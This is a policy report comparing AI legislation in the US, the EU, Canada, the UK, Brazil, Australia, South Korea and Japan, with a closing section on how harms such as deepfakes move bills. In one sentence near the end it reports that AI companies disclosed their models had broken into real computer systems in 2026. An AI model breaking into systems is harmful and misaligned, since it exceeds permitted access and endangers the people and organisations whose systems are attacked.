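Bullock's case for federal action relies more on expertise. He argues that the federal government will have to respond if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, and that it can't hire and train the necessary staff in a few months. He points to June 12, 2026, when the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Officials had no law designed for the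 situation. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a dangerous model in an emergency, with a hearing for the developer and court review. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds.

Critics reply that Congress has not earned this trust. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objects to leaving oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Bullock himself doubts that the Commerce Department would make the work a priority. Solving these problems does not require broad preemption, and Congress could build federal expertise while leaving state laws alone. The difficulty is political, since preemption is the reason many companies and Republicans are willing to negotiate.

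### The case for state experiment

Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, argued in a letter against preemption that states can try a rule, see what goes wrong and change it (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). She cited Utah, which updated its AI law in 2025 to address mental health chatbots. The June draft supports her argument, because its sponsors copied some of the transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53.

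Bullock adds that states can pass AI laws much more easily than Congress can. If Congress froze state law in 2026 and then did nothing else, the country might be left with 2026 rules for much more capable models. The three-year limit in the June draft was meant to prevent this by forcing Congress to revisit the subject. The draft would still have blocked the state laws that legislators might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

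The main objection to state experiments is that they affect people in other states. If California requires a change in how developers train a model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they can't vote in California. This objection is weaker for rules on use, because a company can turn off a hiring tool in one state and keep selling it in others. State experiments also provide little evidence if the laws never take effect. Colorado spent two years arguing over its 2024 act and replaced it before it took effect, so nobody learned whether the yearly assessments it required would reduce discrimination.

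### After the November election

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so another broad moratorium on state AI laws is very unlikely. They can keep it out of budget and defense bills, where Republicans tried to put it in 2025. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own AI framework, with fewer concessions on preemption, to Trahan's compromise. Her move to a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, suggests that she expects the same.

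Democrats were already working on other plans. Maria Cantwell released her principles on the same October day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Any such bill would still need at least four Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and then Trump's signature. A federal floor makes those votes harder to get because it gives companies new federal duties without relief from stricter state ones. Even Anthropic, which supports federal safety rules, included some preemption of state law in its draft bill. Democrats who insist on a floor may therefore lose the industry support that made a federal bill look possible in 2026.

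The election doesn't end the pressure on states, since the Justice Department's task force and the Federal Trade Commission can continue without Congress. But it does change the risk for sponsors of state bills, because the ceiling Republicans wanted could have overridden strict state laws, whereas Trahan's floor would override weak ones.

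## The European Union: one law passed, one proposal withdrawn

In 2024 the European Union enacted the AI Act, the kind of broad AI law that Congress has not passed. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. It stalled, and the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Most EU proposals become law, so the withdrawal is the more unusual outcome.

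### Why most proposals pass

Golub (2023), in *EUPROPS*, tracked the outcomes of almost 30,000 EU proposals made from 1958 to 2021. For most years up to 2015, about 90% of the proposals made that year eventually passed. The share then fell to below 80% for proposals made in 2017 and 2019, though some of those were probably still pending when he last checked in July 2023.

About 90% of these proposals are regulations or decisions, many of them routine. Directives, which member countries have to write into their own law, are a better comparison for contested bills. The directives that passed typically took about 600 days, compared with 70 for regulations, but in most years the EU still adopted about 85% or more of proposed directives.

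Much of the filtering of EU laws happens before they are formally proposed. The Commission consults governments, companies and other groups before it introduces a proposal, and it has little reason to propose something that governments will reject. *Anticipating Resistance* (Häge and Toshkov, 2011) tested whether the Commission holds back for this reason, using a count of the directives it proposed from 1976 to 2003. The Commission proposed more when national governments favored closer European integration, which is consistent with trying to avoid rejection. But the evidence is indirect, because the ideas it dropped left no record.

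Parliament can't introduce laws, but it can ask the Commission to propose them. In October 2020, it asked for rules that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable for harm even if they weren't at fault. The Commission's liability proposal two years later still required fault. A member of the US Congress could have introduced the stricter version as a bill, and trackers would have counted it among the bills that failed.

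EU proposals don't lapse at an election, so the new Parliament had to decide in 2019 what to do with 130 unfinished ones. It continued work on 117, started over on three and asked the Commission to withdraw ten, according to the European Parliament's report on its 2019–2024 term. *Unfinished business* (Metsola, 2024), a letter from Parliament's president to the Council, still listed a 2004 proposal on trade with the northern part of Cyprus.

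An early count can therefore make the EU look much less productive than it is. In April 2024, *The six policy priorities of the von der Leyen Commission* (Bassot, 2024) found that 57% of the 526 initiatives the Commission had submitted since 2019 had been adopted. Some were strategies and action plans that needed no vote. Of the initiatives not yet adopted, 199 were close to adoption or advancing normally, and only 26 were blocked or moving very slowly.

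Most EU proposals that fail are withdrawn by the Commission. The EU's top court ruled in 2015 that the Commission must justify a withdrawal and can't use it as a veto. Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020), in *Responsive Withdrawal?*, counted 151 announced withdrawals among 1,288 proposals between 2006 and 2018. Proposals were most likely to be withdrawn if they had been pending for years, or if the Commission was in the first or last year of its term. Those with more press coverage were less likely to be withdrawn.

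### How the AI Act came close to failing

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, banning a few uses, putting strict duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software, and setting mostly disclosure requirements for some others. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a year and a half later. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models during negotiations, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from Parliament's research service.

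By autumn 2023, negotiators had made progress on a graduated system with stricter duties for more powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy turned against it. Their joint paper opposed binding rules for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets on each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. There would be no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

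The three governments argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying models, and that the proposed rules were untested. Regulating only use would have left the burden on companies that use software they can't inspect. Small businesses in Colorado later complained of the same problem. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' reversal to pressure from their countries' own AI companies and warned that it could jeopardize the entire act.

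The Council's voting rules made the threat credible. Four or more countries can block a law there if together they have more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, so they needed only one more country.

If negotiations had failed in December 2023, the proposal could have stayed pending. But Parliament faced an election in June 2024, and the next negotiators might have wanted a weaker law. The three governments objected to only one chapter of the proposal. The act in its final form was therefore at real risk in November 2023, but some AI law might well have passed later.

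### The December compromise

The Commission offered a text that kept the graduated system but weakened the rules. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. The table shows the main disputes and how the final act settled them.

| Issue | Positions before the deal | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Parliament wanted binding duties; France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct | Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models |
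| The most capable models | The same dispute | Developers must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft; the act presumes that a model qualifies above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Penalties for model developers | The three governments wanted none at first | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
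| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Parliament wanted a complete ban; governments wanted exceptions | Banned, except for listed purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack |

The three governments accepted binding rules but got part of what they had asked for. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and they had a year without fines. Parliament kept the rules for models but gave way on police use of facial recognition. Negotiators settled these points as a package, so it is hard to tell which concession was made in exchange for which. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

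The definition of AI also changed. The 2021 proposal covered software developed with any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning, systems built on hand-written logic and ordinary statistical methods. Critics said this would cover much conventional software. The Council removed statistical methods in its December 2022 version, and Parliament dropped the list in June 2023 in favor of wording close to that of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

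The final act covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that rejects every borrower below a fixed income is therefore outside the EU's definition, though its status was debatable under Colorado's 2024 act. The EU act thus came to cover less simple software, but it also gained duties for large models.

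### What the liability directive would have done

To win damages in a typical negligence case, a victim has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused harm. This is difficult when software made the decision and only the company can inspect it. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such cases easier to prove.

Suppose a rejected job applicant believes that an employer's ranking software scored older people lower. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have asked the employer for evidence about the system. If it refused and she had enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court could have ordered it to hand over the relevant evidence. The court would have had this power because hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act. If the employer disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care unless the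 employer proved otherwise.

Otherwise, the applicant would have had to prove fault herself, for example by showing that the employer had ignored its duty to monitor the system. If the fault had probably influenced the ranking, and the ranking had harmed her, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the ranking. The employer could have rebutted this presumption by showing that something else was the cause. The aim was to protect people harmed by AI about as well as people harmed by other technologies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

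### Why the Commission withdrew it

IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the technology industry was pushing for simpler rules. Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the lead committee, legal affairs, to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. National governments had held only preliminary discussions.

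Opponents could also point to newer laws. Once the EU had adopted the AI Act and a revised directive on product liability, people questioned whether it still needed this one, according to the law firm Wiggin. The revised product directive lets people claim compensation for defective software without proving fault, but mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help the rejected applicant, so the overlap was only partial. (Wiggin also writes that Parliament adopted the AI Liability Directive in March 2024. Metsola's letter shows that Parliament had not yet taken a position that November. The vote in March was on the product directive.)

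On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced in its work program that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI regulation. American pressure may have contributed, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says the proposal's prospects were already poor. The timing fits the pattern Reh and colleagues found, since a new Commission had taken office in December 2024.

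The stated reason was a prediction, because neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on the proposal. Three months earlier, Parliament had put the directive on its list of files to resume, and Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, wanted to continue. The proposal was less than two and a half years old, not especially old for a directive. Still, it was unlikely to pass soon, because one of Parliament's committees wanted to reject it and governments had barely discussed it.

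Axel Voss, the German member who led Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty, corporate power imbalances and a Wild West approach". Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that other members and some governments also tried but failed to save the proposal. The Commission officially withdrew it, along with 31 other proposals, on October 6, 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals*, 2025).

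Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her concern was reasonable because each country would have written the directive into its own law and could have kept rules more favorable to victims. But without the directive, victims depend on 27 national liability laws that already differ. The Commission could have proposed a regulation instead if it wanted uniform rules.

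### Delay after enactment

After the AI Act became law, the technical standards that companies would use to meet its high-risk duties were late. Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Governments and Parliament disagreed over how to treat AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, which delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, and the amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the deadline (Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). It took effect on July 27. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the act itself. As in Colorado, the duties would have begun if lawmakers had done nothing.

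| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment also eased requirements for some kinds of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But it added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause on regulation.

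In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendment for changing too little. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. But even without other changes, the delay means that a job applicant assessed by one of these systems has to wait 16 more months for the act's protections, and companies have that much longer to lobby for weaker ones.

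This may be a common pattern in the EU. In 2025 the EU also postponed parts of its law on corporate sustainability reporting after companies complained about the cost. Opponents of an EU proposal can't count on an election or the end of a session to kill it. If they lose the negotiation, they have another chance to oppose the law in the years between its enactment and the date its first duties take effect.

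### Comparing enactment rates

An adoption rate near 90% in the EU and an enactment rate of around 2.5% for AI bills in Congress don't show that Europeans find it 36 times easier to agree on AI. Suppose that 100 ideas for AI laws circulate in each system and that ten become law in each. If American legislators introduce all 100 as bills, the enactment rate is 10%. If the Commission drops 88 of them and proposes 12, the rate is 83%. (These numbers are invented.)

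It would be fairer to compare Commission proposals with US bills that a committee has agreed to mark up, because someone who controls the agenda has already selected both. Alternatively, researchers could start earlier in the process and count the laws that members of the European Parliament asked for.

The EU has too few AI proposals for a useful enactment rate of its own. Counting only the AI Act and the liability directive gives 50%, and adding the Omnibus, which is mainly a delay, raises it to 67%. A separate count of duties in force would also help, because the AI Act counts as enacted from 2024 although it takes effect in stages. Its first bans have applied since February 2025, but in December 2026 its main duties for hiring software were still a year away.

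## Canada, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Australia, South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have each enacted a general AI law. Governments or legislators in Canada, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Australia also proposed one, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Canada's bill died in committee, Brazil's has passed one of two chambers, and the British and Australian governments never introduced the laws they had proposed.

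### Canada's AI act inside a privacy bill

In Canada, a bill goes through committee and a final vote in the House of Commons, then again in the Senate. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which proposed two privacy acts and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

AIDA would have required companies responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output, keep records, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if it was likely to cause serious harm. Fines could have reached the greater of C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for breaching these duties, and the greater of C$25 million or 5% for the worst offenses.

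Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left it to regulations to define which systems were high-impact, and the government expected to spend about two more years writing them. A bank couldn't tell from the bill whether its lending software would be covered, and members of Parliament had to vote on duties without knowing who would bear them.

In September 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for AIDA, told the House industry committee that the government would amend the bill, but he didn't provide the full text of the amendments until late November, 17 months after introducing the bill. They listed seven kinds of high-impact systems, including software for hiring, health care and moderating online content, and added duties for general-purpose models. The amendments answered much of the criticism, but witnesses had spent the autumn testifying about a text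 that the minister had already decided to change.

The privacy acts caused a separate delay. They came first in the bill, so the committee began amending them in spring 2024, but it got stuck on a proposed privacy tribunal and never reached AIDA's clauses. Unlike the US defense bill, privacy reform did not have to pass, so combining it with AIDA added disputes without adding a deadline.

Canada's governor general prorogued Parliament on January 6, 2025, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, which ended the session and killed the bill. Parliament could have restored it in a new session, but an election followed in April.

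AIDA probably would not have passed anyway. After more than 20 months, the committee had not finished reviewing the first of the bill's three acts, and the bill still needed to pass its final House votes and go through the whole Senate process. Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority, and the New Democrats had ended their agreement to support them in September 2024. Later that month, a dispute over government documents began to block nearly all other business in the House. An election was also due by October 2025. The best argument that AIDA could have passed is that the House had approved it in principle in 2023 and the government could have given up the tribunal to save time. That might have saved the privacy acts, but AIDA was the last of the three acts the committee would consider.

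The next government showed little interest in reviving it. Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that Canada had overemphasized warnings and regulation.

### Britain's postponed bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has tried twice to pass an AI bill without the backing of ministers, who control most of the Commons timetable. His bill would have created an AI regulator and required companies to have AI officers, according to Burges Salmon's *AI regulations for the UK*. The regulator would have checked that existing regulators worked consistently and left no gaps between them (Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*).

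Lord Holmes first introduced the bill in November 2023, and it reached its third reading in the Lords on May 10, 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). The Lords had skipped the committee stage, which they do when nobody proposes an amendment. Twelve days after the third reading, the prime minister called an election, and the bill lapsed.

Lord Holmes reintroduced the same text in March 2025. Whittaker warned at the time, in *AI Regulations for the UK*, that relatively few such bills from the Lords become law. The bill never got past first reading, a formality without debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), and it lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. Lord Holmes again called for an AI bill "now" in a Lords debate that June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026).

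The Labour government elected in 2024 had a narrower plan. In its first King's Speech, which sets out the laws that ministers intend to propose, it promised to seek legislation on the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but the speech didn't include an AI bill, as BusinessCloud noted. Lord Vallance, then a science minister, later told the Lords that the government was preparing a consultation on AI legislation. Lord Holmes replied that he had hoped to read it over the summer (Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*).

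The next King's Speech, in May 2026, covered cybersecurity, digital IDs and facial recognition but again had no standalone AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). In July, a minister discussing AI legislation in the Lords pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill, meant to help the country benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

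Andy Burnham had become prime minister by the autumn, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids the training itself. Even a ban on training in Britain would not affect models that companies train abroad and sell there.

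A few days later, Narayan sounded more open to legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech on October 12 (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The same day, he told Parliament that the government might add rules on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords. He mentioned reporting near misses and studying AI incidents as possibilities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government tabled an amendment on learning from AI-related cyber incidents, with the details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If the amendment passes, Britain will have some rules on AI incidents, but trackers will still have no British AI bill to count.

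On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British law. For instance, the government has no legal power to examine a model before release or to stop a company from deploying one, and companies have no general duty to report AI incidents. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. But the committee can only recommend a bill, and ministers decide whether to introduce it.

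Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea of a UK AI law on December 6. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that no country could regulate frontier models alone, and that Britain might lose access to them if it tried. Officials also feared that if Britain created a new regulator, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, could lose its early access to American models (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

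The committee's own report supports part of this argument by noting that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. But the risk that developers would leave depends on what the law requires of them. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws requiring large frontier developers to report serious incidents, so one of them seems unlikely to leave the British market to avoid filing similar reports. A power to block a release might make leaving more likely. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

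The current arrangement is also less secure than Reynolds's warning implies. In October, Narayan said that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for the institute. Britain already had to negotiate for access, even though it had passed no law that might upset the companies.

### Brazil's bill in the second chamber

In Brazil, a bill that starts in the Senate goes next to the Chamber of Deputies. If the deputies change it, senators decide whether to accept the changes before the bill goes to the president. The Senate passed PL 2338/2023, a broad AI bill, in December 2024.

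Brazil's AI bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. It would ban a few uses and require companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems. People affected by those systems could ask for an explanation and a human review. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of revenue for each violation. According to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), AI developers would also have to pay rights holders, and the bill was still in the Chamber in November 2026.

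Brazil's deputies had several chances to vote on the country's AI bill in 2026. In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still writing their version and that progress depended on talking to the Senate first (Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections.

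Motta's wish for a prior agreement makes sense because, under Brazil's rules, if the deputies rewrote the bill without consulting the senators, the senators could reject the changes and send their own 2024 text to the president. But waiting also spared deputies from choosing, just before an election, between technology companies and the artists and publishers who want payment. The reported reasons don't show which consideration mattered more.

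Deputies have kept working on narrower proposals. In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights, with transparency rules, human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Much of this overlaps with the Senate's bill. According to Startupi, Brazil's electoral court set strict requirements for the use of AI in the 2026 campaign before either bill became law.

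By October, the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to PL 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Attached bills move together. When one passes, the Chamber normally shelves the rest, so even a law that took ideas from all of them would appear in a tracker as one success and 37 failures.

Brazil's new Chamber of Deputies takes office in February 2027. Its rules shelve many unfinished bills at the end of a term, but not those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338 will survive. New deputies may still want to reopen the bill's text.

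### Australia's decision not to legislate

An Australian bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where the government usually needs votes from other parties. The country's main AI proposal never reached either chamber.

In September 2024 Australia's industry department published a paper proposing ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and deployers would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep records, allow human oversight, give people a way to challenge decisions and show that they were complying. Under the paper's three options, the government could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or pass a single AI act for the whole economy. The department published a nearly identical voluntary standard at the same time.

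In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails for AI. Its official reason was that Australia already had strong laws that apply regardless of the technology a company uses, such as consumer protection, privacy and discrimination law. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, and a new AI safety institute would help them find gaps. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended that ministers pause the guardrails until they had finished reviewing existing law for gaps.

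Governor Youngkin gave much the same reason for his veto in Virginia. In both cases, the argument is weaker when people can't see how software treated them, which several of the guardrails would have helped them find out. It is stronger when the harm is visible, as when a chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund.

Politics may have contributed too. Ed Husic, the minister whose department wrote the proposal, lost his post after the May 2025 election and then argued publicly for an AI act. His successor, Tim Ayres, published the plan that dropped the guardrails.

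### How South Korea and Japan passed theirs

South Korea's legislature, the National Assembly, has a single chamber, and its committees often combine competing bills into one before the full chamber votes. In late 2024 the science and technology committee combined 19 AI bills, from members of both main parties, into the AI Basic Act. The Assembly passed it on December 26, with 260 of the 264 members present in favor. The parties agreed on AI despite their conflict over most other issues. Twelve days earlier, the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law.

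South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label realistic fakes. Providers of high-impact systems, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, keep a human in charge and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties.

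South Korea's penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The Korean fine applies only to a few violations, such as failing to notify users or ignoring a government order, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The South Korean Assembly's earlier attempt shows that combining bills does not guarantee they will pass. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven AI bills into one, which lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The merged bill included a principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later, which civil society groups and the national human rights commission opposed. Legislators left that principle out of the 2024 act and added more duties for companies, making the act stricter than the bill that lapsed.

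Japan's process was simpler. Most bills that become law there come from the cabinet, and a bill must normally pass both houses of the Diet. The cabinet approved its bill to promote AI on February 28, 2025. The lower house passed it in April and the upper house on May 28, three months after the cabinet's approval. The governing coalition had lost its majority in the lower house the previous autumn, so it needed votes from other parties.

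The Japanese law sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law contains no fines. Japan's government, like Australia's, relies on existing laws to punish harm. A list of enacted AI laws would include Japan but not Australia, although neither country has a general AI law under which it could fine a company.

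### Comparing the six

| Country and proposal | Government sponsorship | Duties on companies | Bundling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA | Yes | Strict, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue | With two privacy acts | Died in committee, January 2025 |
| UK, Lord Holmes's bill | No | New regulator and company AI officers | None | Passed the Lords in 2024, then lapsed; second attempt lapsed in 2026 |
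| UK, frontier model bill | Promised in 2024 | No text published | Some AI rules proposed for a cybersecurity bill | Never introduced |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | No, introduced by the Senate's president | Strict, with fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue | 37 other proposals attached | Passed the Senate; pending in the Chamber |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails | Yes, until 2025 | Fairly strict, with penalties undecided | None | Never introduced |
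| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Ministry support for members' bills | Moderate, with fines of up to about $20,000 | 19 AI bills merged | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan, AI promotion law | Yes | Cooperation, without fines | None | Enacted in May 2025 |

Government sponsorship was not enough to pass Canada's bill, and South Korea's legislators passed theirs without it, though they had the science ministry's support. More notably, no proposal became law against the government's wishes. Lord Holmes's bill met almost no resistance in the Lords, but without ministers' help it would have had to compete for the few Fridays that the Commons sets aside for private members' bills.

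The effect of bundling depended on what legislators combined. The 19 Korean bills all dealt with AI, so merging them gave their sponsors a stake in the merged bill and removed competing texts. Canada's bill tied AI to a separate dispute over privacy. Brazil's attached proposals are more like Korea's, but the deputies have not yet agreed on a combined text.

Leaving important details to later regulation doesn't seem to have been enough by itself to stop a bill. Critics attacked Canada's AIDA for it, but South Korea's act passed even though it also leaves much to government decrees. The Korean act does at least list the main high-impact fields in the law itself, as Champagne's late amendments would have done for AIDA.

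The two enacted laws, in South Korea and Japan, have the weakest penalties of the proposals whose penalties are known, and both had support from several parties. The effects of weak penalties and broad support are hard to separate, because rival parties can agree more easily on a law that costs companies little. After an earlier South Korean bill failed, legislators added duties and won nearly every vote. Small fines may therefore matter more than having few duties, or the Korean opposition may have wanted stronger protections before it would agree.

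A comparison of six chosen countries can't show which of these features caused a law to pass. If exactly two of the six share a feature by chance, the probability that they are the two that passed laws is 1 in 15, because there are 15 ways to pick two countries from six. With four independent features of that kind, the probability that at least one matches the two successes is about 24% (1 − (14/15)⁴). The choice of countries also affects the result. Adding just the EU would break the link between small fines and success, because its AI Act passed with large ones.

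## Events that move bills, and events that do not

Some AI bills start moving only after somebody has been hurt. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and legislative attention to a problem. Deepfake images of teenage girls led to a federal law in 2025, and more than a dozen states have passed laws on companion chatbots after several young users died. AI companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems, but by early December Congress had not responded with a law on frontier models.

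### What the theory predicts

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. In one, people compete to draw officials' attention to problems. In another, experts and advocates work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including which party governs and what elected officials think the public wants.

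When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Someone who has promoted a proposal for years can then offer it as the answer to the current problem. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, Kingdon built on a 1972 model of organizations full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

Thomas Birkland later made focusing events easier to measure. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will get.

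Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Birkland concluded that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results because the politics of nuclear power were already polarized. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on issues with this much conflict, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

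An event can raise attention, but it can't write a bill or settle a dispute between the parties. It should therefore help most when a drafted bill and a majority willing to pass it already exist. Suppose that a bill needs attention, an agreed text and a willing majority, and that an event raises the chance of attention from 20% to 90%. If the bill has a 90% chance of each of the other two, its chance of passing rises from 16% to 73%. If it has only a 30% chance of each, its chance rises from about 2% to 8%. (These numbers are invented.)

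Kingdon's framework is hard to test, partly because he designed it to explain how subjects reach the agenda, not which bills pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics also complain that researchers define its terms inconsistently. If researchers decide that a policy window was open only after seeing a law pass, their findings will always support the theory.

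### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, teenagers Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey each learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them. Platforms and schools did little to help, according to *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025). Berry's mother contacted Ted Cruz's office, which drafted a bill, and Amy Klobuchar joined as the lead Democrat.

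Sponsors introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on June 18, 2024, and the Senate passed it on December 3 (The Lobby News, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2024). The vote was unanimous, but the House took no action. Supporters tried to put the bill into a year-end spending deal, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged lawmakers to reject it. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

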